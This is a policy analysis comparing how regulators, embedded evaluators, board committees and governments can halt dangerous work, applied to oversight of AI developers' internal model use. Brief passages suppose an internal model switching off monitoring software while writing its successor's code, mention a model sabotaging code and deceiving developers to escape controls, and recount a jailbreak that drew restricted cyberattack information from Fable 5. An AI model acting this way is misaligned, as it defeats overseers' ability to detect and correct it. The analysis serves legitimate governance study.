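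The Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies germs that an enemy might use as weapons, such as those that cause Ebola and plague. It needs a civilian agency's permission to do this work, because the Federal Select Agent Program requires any laboratory that holds listed germs or toxins, including a military one, to register with the CDC or the Agriculture Department. A registration lasts up to three years, and inspectors may arrive without warning. Possessing a listed germ without registration can bring up to five years in prison.

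CDC inspectors visited the institute in June 2019. Floods in May 2018 had damaged the steam plant that sterilised its wastewater, and the chemical system that replaced it had leaked. The inspectors also found that staff had broken safety procedures, in one case propping open a door while they removed a large amount of dangerous waste. On 15 July the CDC ordered the institute to stop work with the listed germs, and within days it suspended the institute's registration.

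The CDC could stop the work because conditions were unsafe. It did not have to show that anyone had fallen ill or that germs had escaped, and it knew of no such harm. It also did not need the Army's agreement. A laboratory in this position can appeal, but it has to stop work in the meantime. The CDC let part of the research resume in late November 2019 and restored full operations in late March 2020. All of the institute's work with the listed germs had stopped for about four months, and some of it for about eight.

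Local and national newspapers reported the closure in early August, around three weeks after the order. The institute confirmed it and described the wastewater problem. The CDC declined to give its reasons, citing national security, and the law restricts what it can reveal about registered laboratories. Reporters later obtained inspection findings through records requests. The public therefore learned of the closure while it still mattered, although most of the detail came later.

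Some hazards went undetected at registered laboratories. For more than a decade, the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent other laboratories anthrax samples that it believed were dead, but some were live. Dugway was registered and inspectors had been there repeatedly, but a private laboratory in Maryland noticed the problem in May 2015.

Secret AI work resembles this research in some ways. Stix and colleagues compared AI with several dangerous industries and counted biological agents among the most similar, because harm from either can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. A laboratory can also halt its experiments and keep the germs in a freezer, much as a developer could stop using a model without deleting its weights. But the Federal Select Agent Program covers listed germs and toxins, not software. The legal research group LawAI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight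 of Frontier AI Models* places the programme among the "somewhat less promising" existing powers that the US government might apply to AI.

### Clinical holds

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must send the FDA an application with its laboratory results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects by issuing a clinical hold. The FDA can also issue a hold while the trial is under way.

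The FDA can impose a hold if a trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the doctors running it are unqualified, or if the company has given too little information to judge the risk. The last ground is unusually helpful to an overseer because a company cannot gain by keeping the agency uninformed. Companies must also report unexpected reactions they suspect the drug caused, within seven days if the reactions are fatal or life-threatening and within 15 days if they are otherwise serious.

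When the danger is immediate, the FDA can order a hold by telephone and then explain it in writing within 30 days. In less urgent cases it tries to settle the problem with the company first. A full hold stops new patients from joining the trial, and patients already in it must stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A partial hold might forbid only doses above a certain level. Once the company sends a complete response to the FDA's objections, the agency has 30 days to answer. If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial still cannot restart until the agency allows it.

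All of this can happen in secret. FDA rules forbid the agency to reveal even that an application exists unless the company has already made it public. Most later-stage trials appear on a public register, but the earliest safety trials don't have to. Publicly traded companies often announce a hold because their investors would want to know, but a private company may say nothing.

In early September 2020 AstraZeneca paused trials of its Covid-19 vaccine after a British volunteer developed serious neurological symptoms. British trials resumed within a week, but the FDA kept the US trial on hold until 23 October. It did not have to prove that the vaccine caused the illness, and it later concluded that the trial could safely resume. The news had reached the public through the press and the company. The hold also showed that the FDA could delay work that the administration favoured, since the US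 government was spending heavily on the vaccine and the White House wanted one quickly.

The FDA's hold is a good model for stopping a commercial activity in confidence, because it lets the company fix the problem privately without exposing its trade secrets. It may suit AI less well when a developer uses a system only on its own computers, because the witnesses are then mostly its employees. In a drug trial, patients, doctors and hospitals outside the company see what happens and can complain to the FDA.

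### A nuclear safety board that can only recommend

Commercial nuclear reactors need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order them to shut down. Most of the Energy Department's weapons plants do not need one, so the department regulates its own contractors. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to watch the plants from outside the department. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. The members and their staff have security clearances. The Board keeps inspectors at major sites and can hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

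When the Board finds a problem, it sends the Energy Secretary a recommendation and publishes it unless it contains secrets. The Secretary has 45 days to publicly accept or reject it. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board may repeat it, and the Secretary then makes a final decision. If the Board judges a threat to be imminent or severe, it also sends the recommendation to the President, who decides. The Board itself cannot stop the work, probably because Congress did not want an independent body to interrupt weapons production.

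Secretaries have usually accepted the Board's recommendations at least in part, since rejecting one means explaining the refusal to Congress and to people who live near the plants. But they can take years to act on a recommendation they have accepted, and the Board cannot order a halt itself. In June 2013, after the Board's staff and others criticised the precautions against accidental nuclear reactions at the Los Alamos plutonium facility, the laboratory's director stopped most of the work there. It took more than three years to resume fully. The shutdown lasted longer than Fort Detrick's, but the director could have chosen not to order it.

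An adviser's access is also easier to restrict. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order limiting which facilities and documents the Board could see. The Board objected that the order conflicted with its founding law, and in December 2019 Congress amended that law to strengthen the Board's right to information. In the meantime, the Board had no power to respond by withholding approval for the department's work. If the department had needed the Board's approval to run a plant, it could hardly have kept the Board out.

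### Work that needs permission and work that continues until someone objects

These systems differ most in what happens when the overseer does nothing.

| Overseer | Activity | If the overseer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | NSA phone records, 2006 to 2015 | Permission ended after about 90 days |
| Surveillance court | Section 702 collection | Collection continues during the court's review |
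| Dutch TIB | Hacking and wiretaps | The operation cannot start, except in an emergency |
| CDC or Agriculture Department | Research on listed germs | Registration ends after three years at most |
| FDA | Drug trials | The trial may start after 30 days and continue |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nuclear weapons plants | The plant keeps operating |

An organisation that needs permission before it starts work has to supply the evidence, and any delay holds up its own plans. When work can continue until someone objects, the overseer has to find the problem and make a case, and the organisation gains from every week of argument. Rockefeller was in this position as an overseer of the NSA programme in 2003. The FDA combines the two approaches. A company must submit its evidence before a trial starts, but the trial can go ahead if the agency doesn't object within a set period, so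 an overworked regulator doesn't block trials by accident. Some proposals for AI would use a similar waiting period before a developer uses a new system internally.

A required permission can become a formality. Walton's court renewed the phone-records programme about ten times based on a false description, and each renewal made the next seem more routine. Stopping an established activity also looks riskier than refusing a new one. In September 2011 Bates meant to extend his deadline by only a week, but he extended it by almost three weeks after the government warned that a one-week extension would disrupt the change from one permission to the next. Shorter intervals between renewals give the overseer more chances to ask questions, but they help only if the overseer has the staff and knowledge to ask good ones.

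Overseers can use their power to stop work more easily if they can stop only part of it. If Walton's only choices had been to end the programme or let it run, he would probably have let it run, because he thought ending it would be imprudent. Instead, he froze the searches and let the collection continue. Similarly, the CDC reopened Fort Detrick in stages, and the FDA can forbid only the higher doses. An overseer of an AI system might let a developer keep a model and study its faults, but forbid using the model to write code for the next one until the developer has fixed the faults.

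An overseer's source of information probably matters as much as its legal power. CDC inspectors walked through the Army's laboratory, while Judges Walton and Bates learned of violations only when the government reported them, years after the violations began. The judges could punish a false statement once they knew about it, but they had no inspectors to send into the NSA. An overseer of AI work who relied on the developer's reports would be in much the same position. Errors might last even longer, because the developer's own staff may not fully understand systems that change every few weeks.

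## What evaluators, auditors and board committees inside AI companies can do

The surveillance court had legal power over the NSA but no staff inside it. Evaluators now working inside AI companies can read internal documents and question employees, but they cannot order anyone to stop. Directors on a company's safety committee have more authority but usually see less of the work.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

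An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators in September 2026 and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. The jobs he listed for them, which did not include stopping work, were to check that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and their training processes are aligned, meaning that the models pursue the goals their developers intended.

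On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story. Anthropic is encouraging its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

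Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic agreed to these terms after some resistance. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

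METR (2026) had already assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons for them when it reviewed the full version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But a company can also keep evidence private by summarising it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns a February report by Anthropic on AI systems that do AI research. METR had no redactions to comment on, but the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of how staff used the models. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

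The ban on seeing model architecture could matter more. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For instance, if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR might notice the effect but be unable to find the cause.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier and has the most access.

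Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Those supervisors work for agencies that can order a bank to end an unsafe practice, and the bank cannot send them away. Anthropic chose METR and is not legally required to keep it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also thinks the team is too small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him as saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread.

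OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on the day Amodei's essay appeared. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, a reprint of a Guardian article. OpenAI had not yet carried out the pledge by mid-October. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, later praised both companies for letting evaluators in but said that neither was giving them the full access it had promised, because protecting intellectual property made that expensive and awkward.

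### The White House Accord's auditors and committees

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee all this.

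The auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is narrower than assessing whether a model is safe, since weak controls can work as intended. The Accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own auditor and method.

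The board committee receives the auditor's reports and must ensure that the company fixes the problems the auditor finds. It might do this by ordering a halt, but the Accord does not expressly give it that power, and a board committee normally has only the powers the full board delegates. A company could also argue that using a model internally is neither training nor deployment, which would put such use outside the monitoring that the auditor and the committee are supposed to check.

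The signatories face no legal penalty for ignoring any of this. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which also reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) identifies a legal risk in the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development. This makes it harder to promise a halt, since a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and companies that agree to stop together may be sued.

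### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a firmer power. It can require safety measures, up to stopping the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent, and one of their conditions concerned the committee. Its members are directors of the nonprofit, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings as an observer.

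The power to stop a release does not help with a system that OpenAI never intends to release. The committee also reviews safety during development, so it could reasonably claim a right to demand safeguards on an internal system, but its authority to order OpenAI to stop using one is much less clear. A separate company policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. But OpenAI wrote that framework and can revise it.

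The public cannot tell how often the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

OpenAI's earlier history shows that directors can struggle to use even an undisputed power. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had not accused him of running an unsafe system, and it explained its decision badly. A committee with a specific, well-documented finding might therefore get more support, but it would still need engineers to carry out its order.

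### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He argued that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and he said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

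The rule appears to restrict only one use of a model, so Anthropic could presumably still test a new system or have it look for security flaws during the two weeks. No law requires the wait, and The Straits Times mentions nobody outside the company who would have to approve an exception, so Anthropic's managers could probably waive it. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described the company's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalise.

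The FDA can use its 30-day waiting period to forbid a drug trial. METR could test the new model during Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and then publish a warning, but the model would still start work on its successor when the period ended unless Anthropic decided otherwise.

### What they could do with a serious finding

Suppose an evaluator learned that a company's newest internal model had been switching off monitoring software while writing training code for its successor. The evaluator's options would depend on their position.

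| Position | Who chooses them | Can they publish? | Can they stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, with limited redactions | No |
| First-tier evaluator at Anthropic | Anthropic | Only with approval | No |
| Outside auditor under the Accord | The company | Depends on the contract | No |
| Board committee under the Accord | The company | Depends on the board | Only if the board lets it |
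| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's nonprofit | Normally confidential | Unclear, though it can stop releases |

Telling the board would be the quickest way to get the model switched off. Directors can order that in an afternoon without a new law or a court hearing, and the Accord gives outside evaluators a way to reach them. Anthropic's directors also have some legal freedom to put safety first, because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. But if the board hears the evidence and decides to keep the model running, an evaluator who cannot publish can do nothing more inside the company.

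An auditor could refuse to give a favourable opinion. When James Comey refused to certify part of the NSA programme in 2004, President Bush renewed the programme without him and agreed to changes only after Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign. Under the Accord, a company can also keep using a model without its auditor's approval. The refusal would embarrass the company only if someone made it public.

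METR could publish its findings, and in November it reported that internal use of AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Anthropic announced its 14-day rule later that month. METR's finding may have contributed, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. The finding was also a measurement that Anthropic had no strong reason to dispute. An accusation that the company was knowingly running a dangerous system would be a harder test of the publication terms, and METR would have to weigh publishing it against the risk of losing access.

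Resignation can draw attention to a problem, but the overseer loses access to the work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit in September and wrote publicly that "neither company is acting responsibly". Anthropic responded that it had always been open about the risks and had built some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Amodei published his first essay on pacing three days after Coxon's warning, but this is weak evidence that the warning prompted it. A three-step plan probably took longer than three days to prepare, and Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

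Resigning is more effective for financial auditors than for AI auditors. When the auditor of an American listed company resigns, the company must announce it within four business days, disclose certain disagreements with the auditor, and ask the auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. The signatories of the Accord did not promise anything similar. An AI auditor who resigned could be bound by a confidentiality agreement, and the company could hire another without announcing it.

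### How far a company can undo its own checks

Private checks have been much faster to set up than public ones. Less than five weeks passed between Amodei's essay and the announcement that METR's staff were inside Anthropic. Australia has responded to the intrusions of 2026 more firmly than most governments, but it does not expect to introduce AI legislation until 2027. METR's staff did not need a subpoena or a committee with the right jurisdiction, and they can check practices that a regulator would see only in a written report. Amodei argues that embedded evaluators can verify "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, and that companies will agree on common standards more easily if outsiders can confirm that everyone is following them.

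But the company decides what it claims. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that eight of the twelve AI companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, had set conditions for halting development. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model whose capabilities reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the replacement as a set of more flexible responses. One executive said that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

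That reason has some force, because a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But it is a better argument for a rule that binds every company than for trusting any single company's promise, and Amodei seems to agree. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the new policy still requires senior executives, the board and a separate trust to approve big advances in capability. He also observes that the company can change the policy at any time, and concludes that readers should treat it as a plan rather than a set of commitments.

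This kind of rewrite can leave an embedded evaluator with no broken rule to report. If METR had been inside Anthropic in January and found that a model had crossed the threshold without adequate safeguards, it could have said that the company was breaking its own rule. In March, METR could have reported the same findings, but the rule would have been gone. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely, but that leaves the judgement to the company. thezvi's second complaint is that Amodei has not explained how he would find out.

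OpenAI cannot drop its committee's power over releases as easily as Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait, because OpenAI promised two attorneys general that the committee would have that power in return for their consent to its restructuring. If OpenAI broke the promise, they could probably take it to court, and California has already sued it over the hacking incidents. Anthropic has no obligation to anyone outside the company to keep its wait.

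## Orders governments can already give AI developers

The two attorneys general bargained with OpenAI, but governments can also give AI developers orders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours the company had switched both off for every customer. The department used export controls, which limit the goods, software and technical information that Americans may pass to foreigners. It did not need a new law or a court order.

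### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. It offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a much smaller group. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a series of prompts that got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon*, cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the finding on 11 June.

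The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got no earlier warning of a national security threat and had 90 minutes to pull the model. Both accounts may be partly true. Amodei argued in several calls with officials that the weakness was narrow, so he knew about the complaint, but he may not have known that an order would follow.

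Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either of two AI models "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, but he did not explain what the danger was.

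Anthropic disputed the danger that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the weakness, which mainly involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It had found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives later signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Sacks had said the same weakness was enough to make a cyber weapon work, and the government has not published evidence that would settle the matter.

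Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export-control bureau uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation needed for a new rule. The bureau had sent such a letter to the chip company Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales to China and Russia. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

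Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in the world.

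The order applied only to foreigners, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off Americans too, but left its older models running.

### Foreign staff and internal use

American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Anthropic employees who were not American citizens or permanent residents therefore lost the right to use the two models. This means the order also restricted internal deployment, and as far as is publicly known, it is the first US government order to a frontier developer to do so.

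Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, pointed out that so many foreigners work at the leading AI companies that applying the same rule to all those companies might make it illegal to develop such models at all. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that the order might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5.

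Export controls restrict who may use a model, but not what the model does. American staff did not need a licence, so Anthropic could legally have kept Mythos 5 writing code for its successor under their supervision. If a cleared overseer found that a model was sabotaging that code, an order like Lutnick's would remove some of the people who might catch the sabotage, while allowing the model to keep working.

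The legal case for the order is also uneven. The export-control bureau told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about the bureau's own rules, under which a foreigner has to receive the technology itself for there to be an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees the answer but never the weights. Commerce might reply that a foreign company could ask a model enough questions to train a copy from its answers, but the bureau has not previously treated the mere possibility of copying as an export.

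The government has a much clearer case when foreign employees work directly with the weights, since the weights are the model. Anthropic also had a possible defence for Fable 5, because the export rules exempt software that is widely available to the public. That defence would not help a developer with a secret model. The government's legal position is therefore strongest against foreign staff and weakest against the customers whom the June order mostly affected.

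### How the order ended

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. The letter of 26 June also let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious use. It also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. The filter also blocked some harmless requests. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic planned to pass some routine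 coding work to an older model while it refined the filter.

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and did not promise the company notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic is keeping them.

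Members of Congress had asked about these points while the order was in force. Two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests the department had relied on, whether rival models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the statute's notice and review procedure for controls on emerging technology, and offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting.

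A company would struggle to get such answers in court because Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June anyway, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide.

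Emergency halts by other regulators can include more protection than this. The FDA must give written reasons after an emergency hold and answer the company's response by a deadline. Those rules would not have slowed the June order. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a "transparent, fair, clear" process.

The order came far faster than a congressional committee could have acted, with about a day between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter. Jassy had no formal role in overseeing AI, and he reportedly took his concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not run the government's AI testing. A cleared overseer with a similar finding could take the same route if their access rules let them tell the government. But the outcome would depend on whether a senior official wanted to act, and the company's standing with the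 administration could affect that. Anthropic was still in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, but Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. He gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test to determine which models count as "covered frontier models" and to write a voluntary framework for those models. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the White House nearly issued the executive order in May but held it back over fears that it would slow American companies. The final version cut the review period from 90 days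 to 30.

Trump also wrote into the order that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, and the administration declined to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models it covers and whether developers may share their models with other governments.

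Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had already argued that the framework amounts to a licensing system. The think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* relies mainly on what happened to OpenAI. On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said that the government had requested the limited launch and that it had told the government who the partners were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

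Conner accepts that a President may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the move against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to a President having that power in secret. An administration could let one party's campaign use a new model before an election and refuse the other, or delay a company's product while a rival's went on sale. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review.

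Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, gave the administration's answer at a House hearing in July. He said the June order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed it, because "is informed" letters do not require the review that licence applications get. He expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but did not think more regulation necessarily meant more security.

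Kessler weakened the claim that the framework is voluntary when he was asked how the government would get the next company to cooperate. He replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Lutnick had written on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A developer can legally skip the review, but it would then have good reason to fear a letter like the one Anthropic received.

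Neither the review nor the threat does much about a model that stays inside the company, because the review takes place before a release and export controls restrict who gets access. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, argues against making release the main checkpoint, because companies in a hurry to launch press testers to finish quickly, and an unreleased model can still be misused or stolen. She suggests that assessors examine the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter.

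On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. It directs security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, according to a passage quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. If an overseer persuaded a developer to withdraw a faulty model from military use, the Pentagon might therefore be able to insist on keeping it.

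### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has a statute of the kind Anthropic asked for. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and adds stricter rules for the most powerful models, whose possible harms it calls systemic risks. The rules began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission, the Union's executive body, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

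The Commission can demand documents from a developer and test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it. Either may ask to see the source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that seems dangerous. The Commission may then open talks with the developer and can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

If that fails, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce a systemic risk if testing has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These are formally requests, but a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.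 The same limit applies to developers that refuse access for testing or supply misleading information.

Developers have rights in this process that Anthropic did not have in June. The Commission must normally hear a developer before it orders a measure or imposes a fine, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel or change a fine. These steps take time, but the Commission can shorten the hearing in urgent cases.

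The Commission's power to act on a model that a developer has never put on the market is much less certain. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But Kwon and Casper think most internal systems would still come under the Act. It covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and under one of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation), a model built into such a system counts as being on the market. Developers nearly always build a model into a larger system when they give it tools and access to their code. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that systems used to speed up commercial AI development would not qualify.

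Under the same recital, the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that automated research is such a process. The Commission could answer that a system which builds the company's next product is essential to that product. This seems the better argument, but no court has decided the question. An American company that used the system only at its American offices could also argue that it had put nothing into service in Europe.

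Even if the Act did cover such a model, the strongest measures, withdrawal and recall, would suit it poorly, because they take a model away from customers and an internal model has none. The Commission would have to rely on its power to request that the developer reduce a risk, and argue that this included limits on what the model may do inside the company. The Commission would also have little information to start with, because a developer must give it a detailed report on a model's abilities only when putting the model on the market. Until then, the Commission would mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

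### California's right to know

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, directly covers developers' internal use of their models. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Kwon and Casper confirm that these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

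The companies must also publish a safety framework that explains how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round their oversight. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Under the law, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report them, and the companies must give them an anonymous way to do so.

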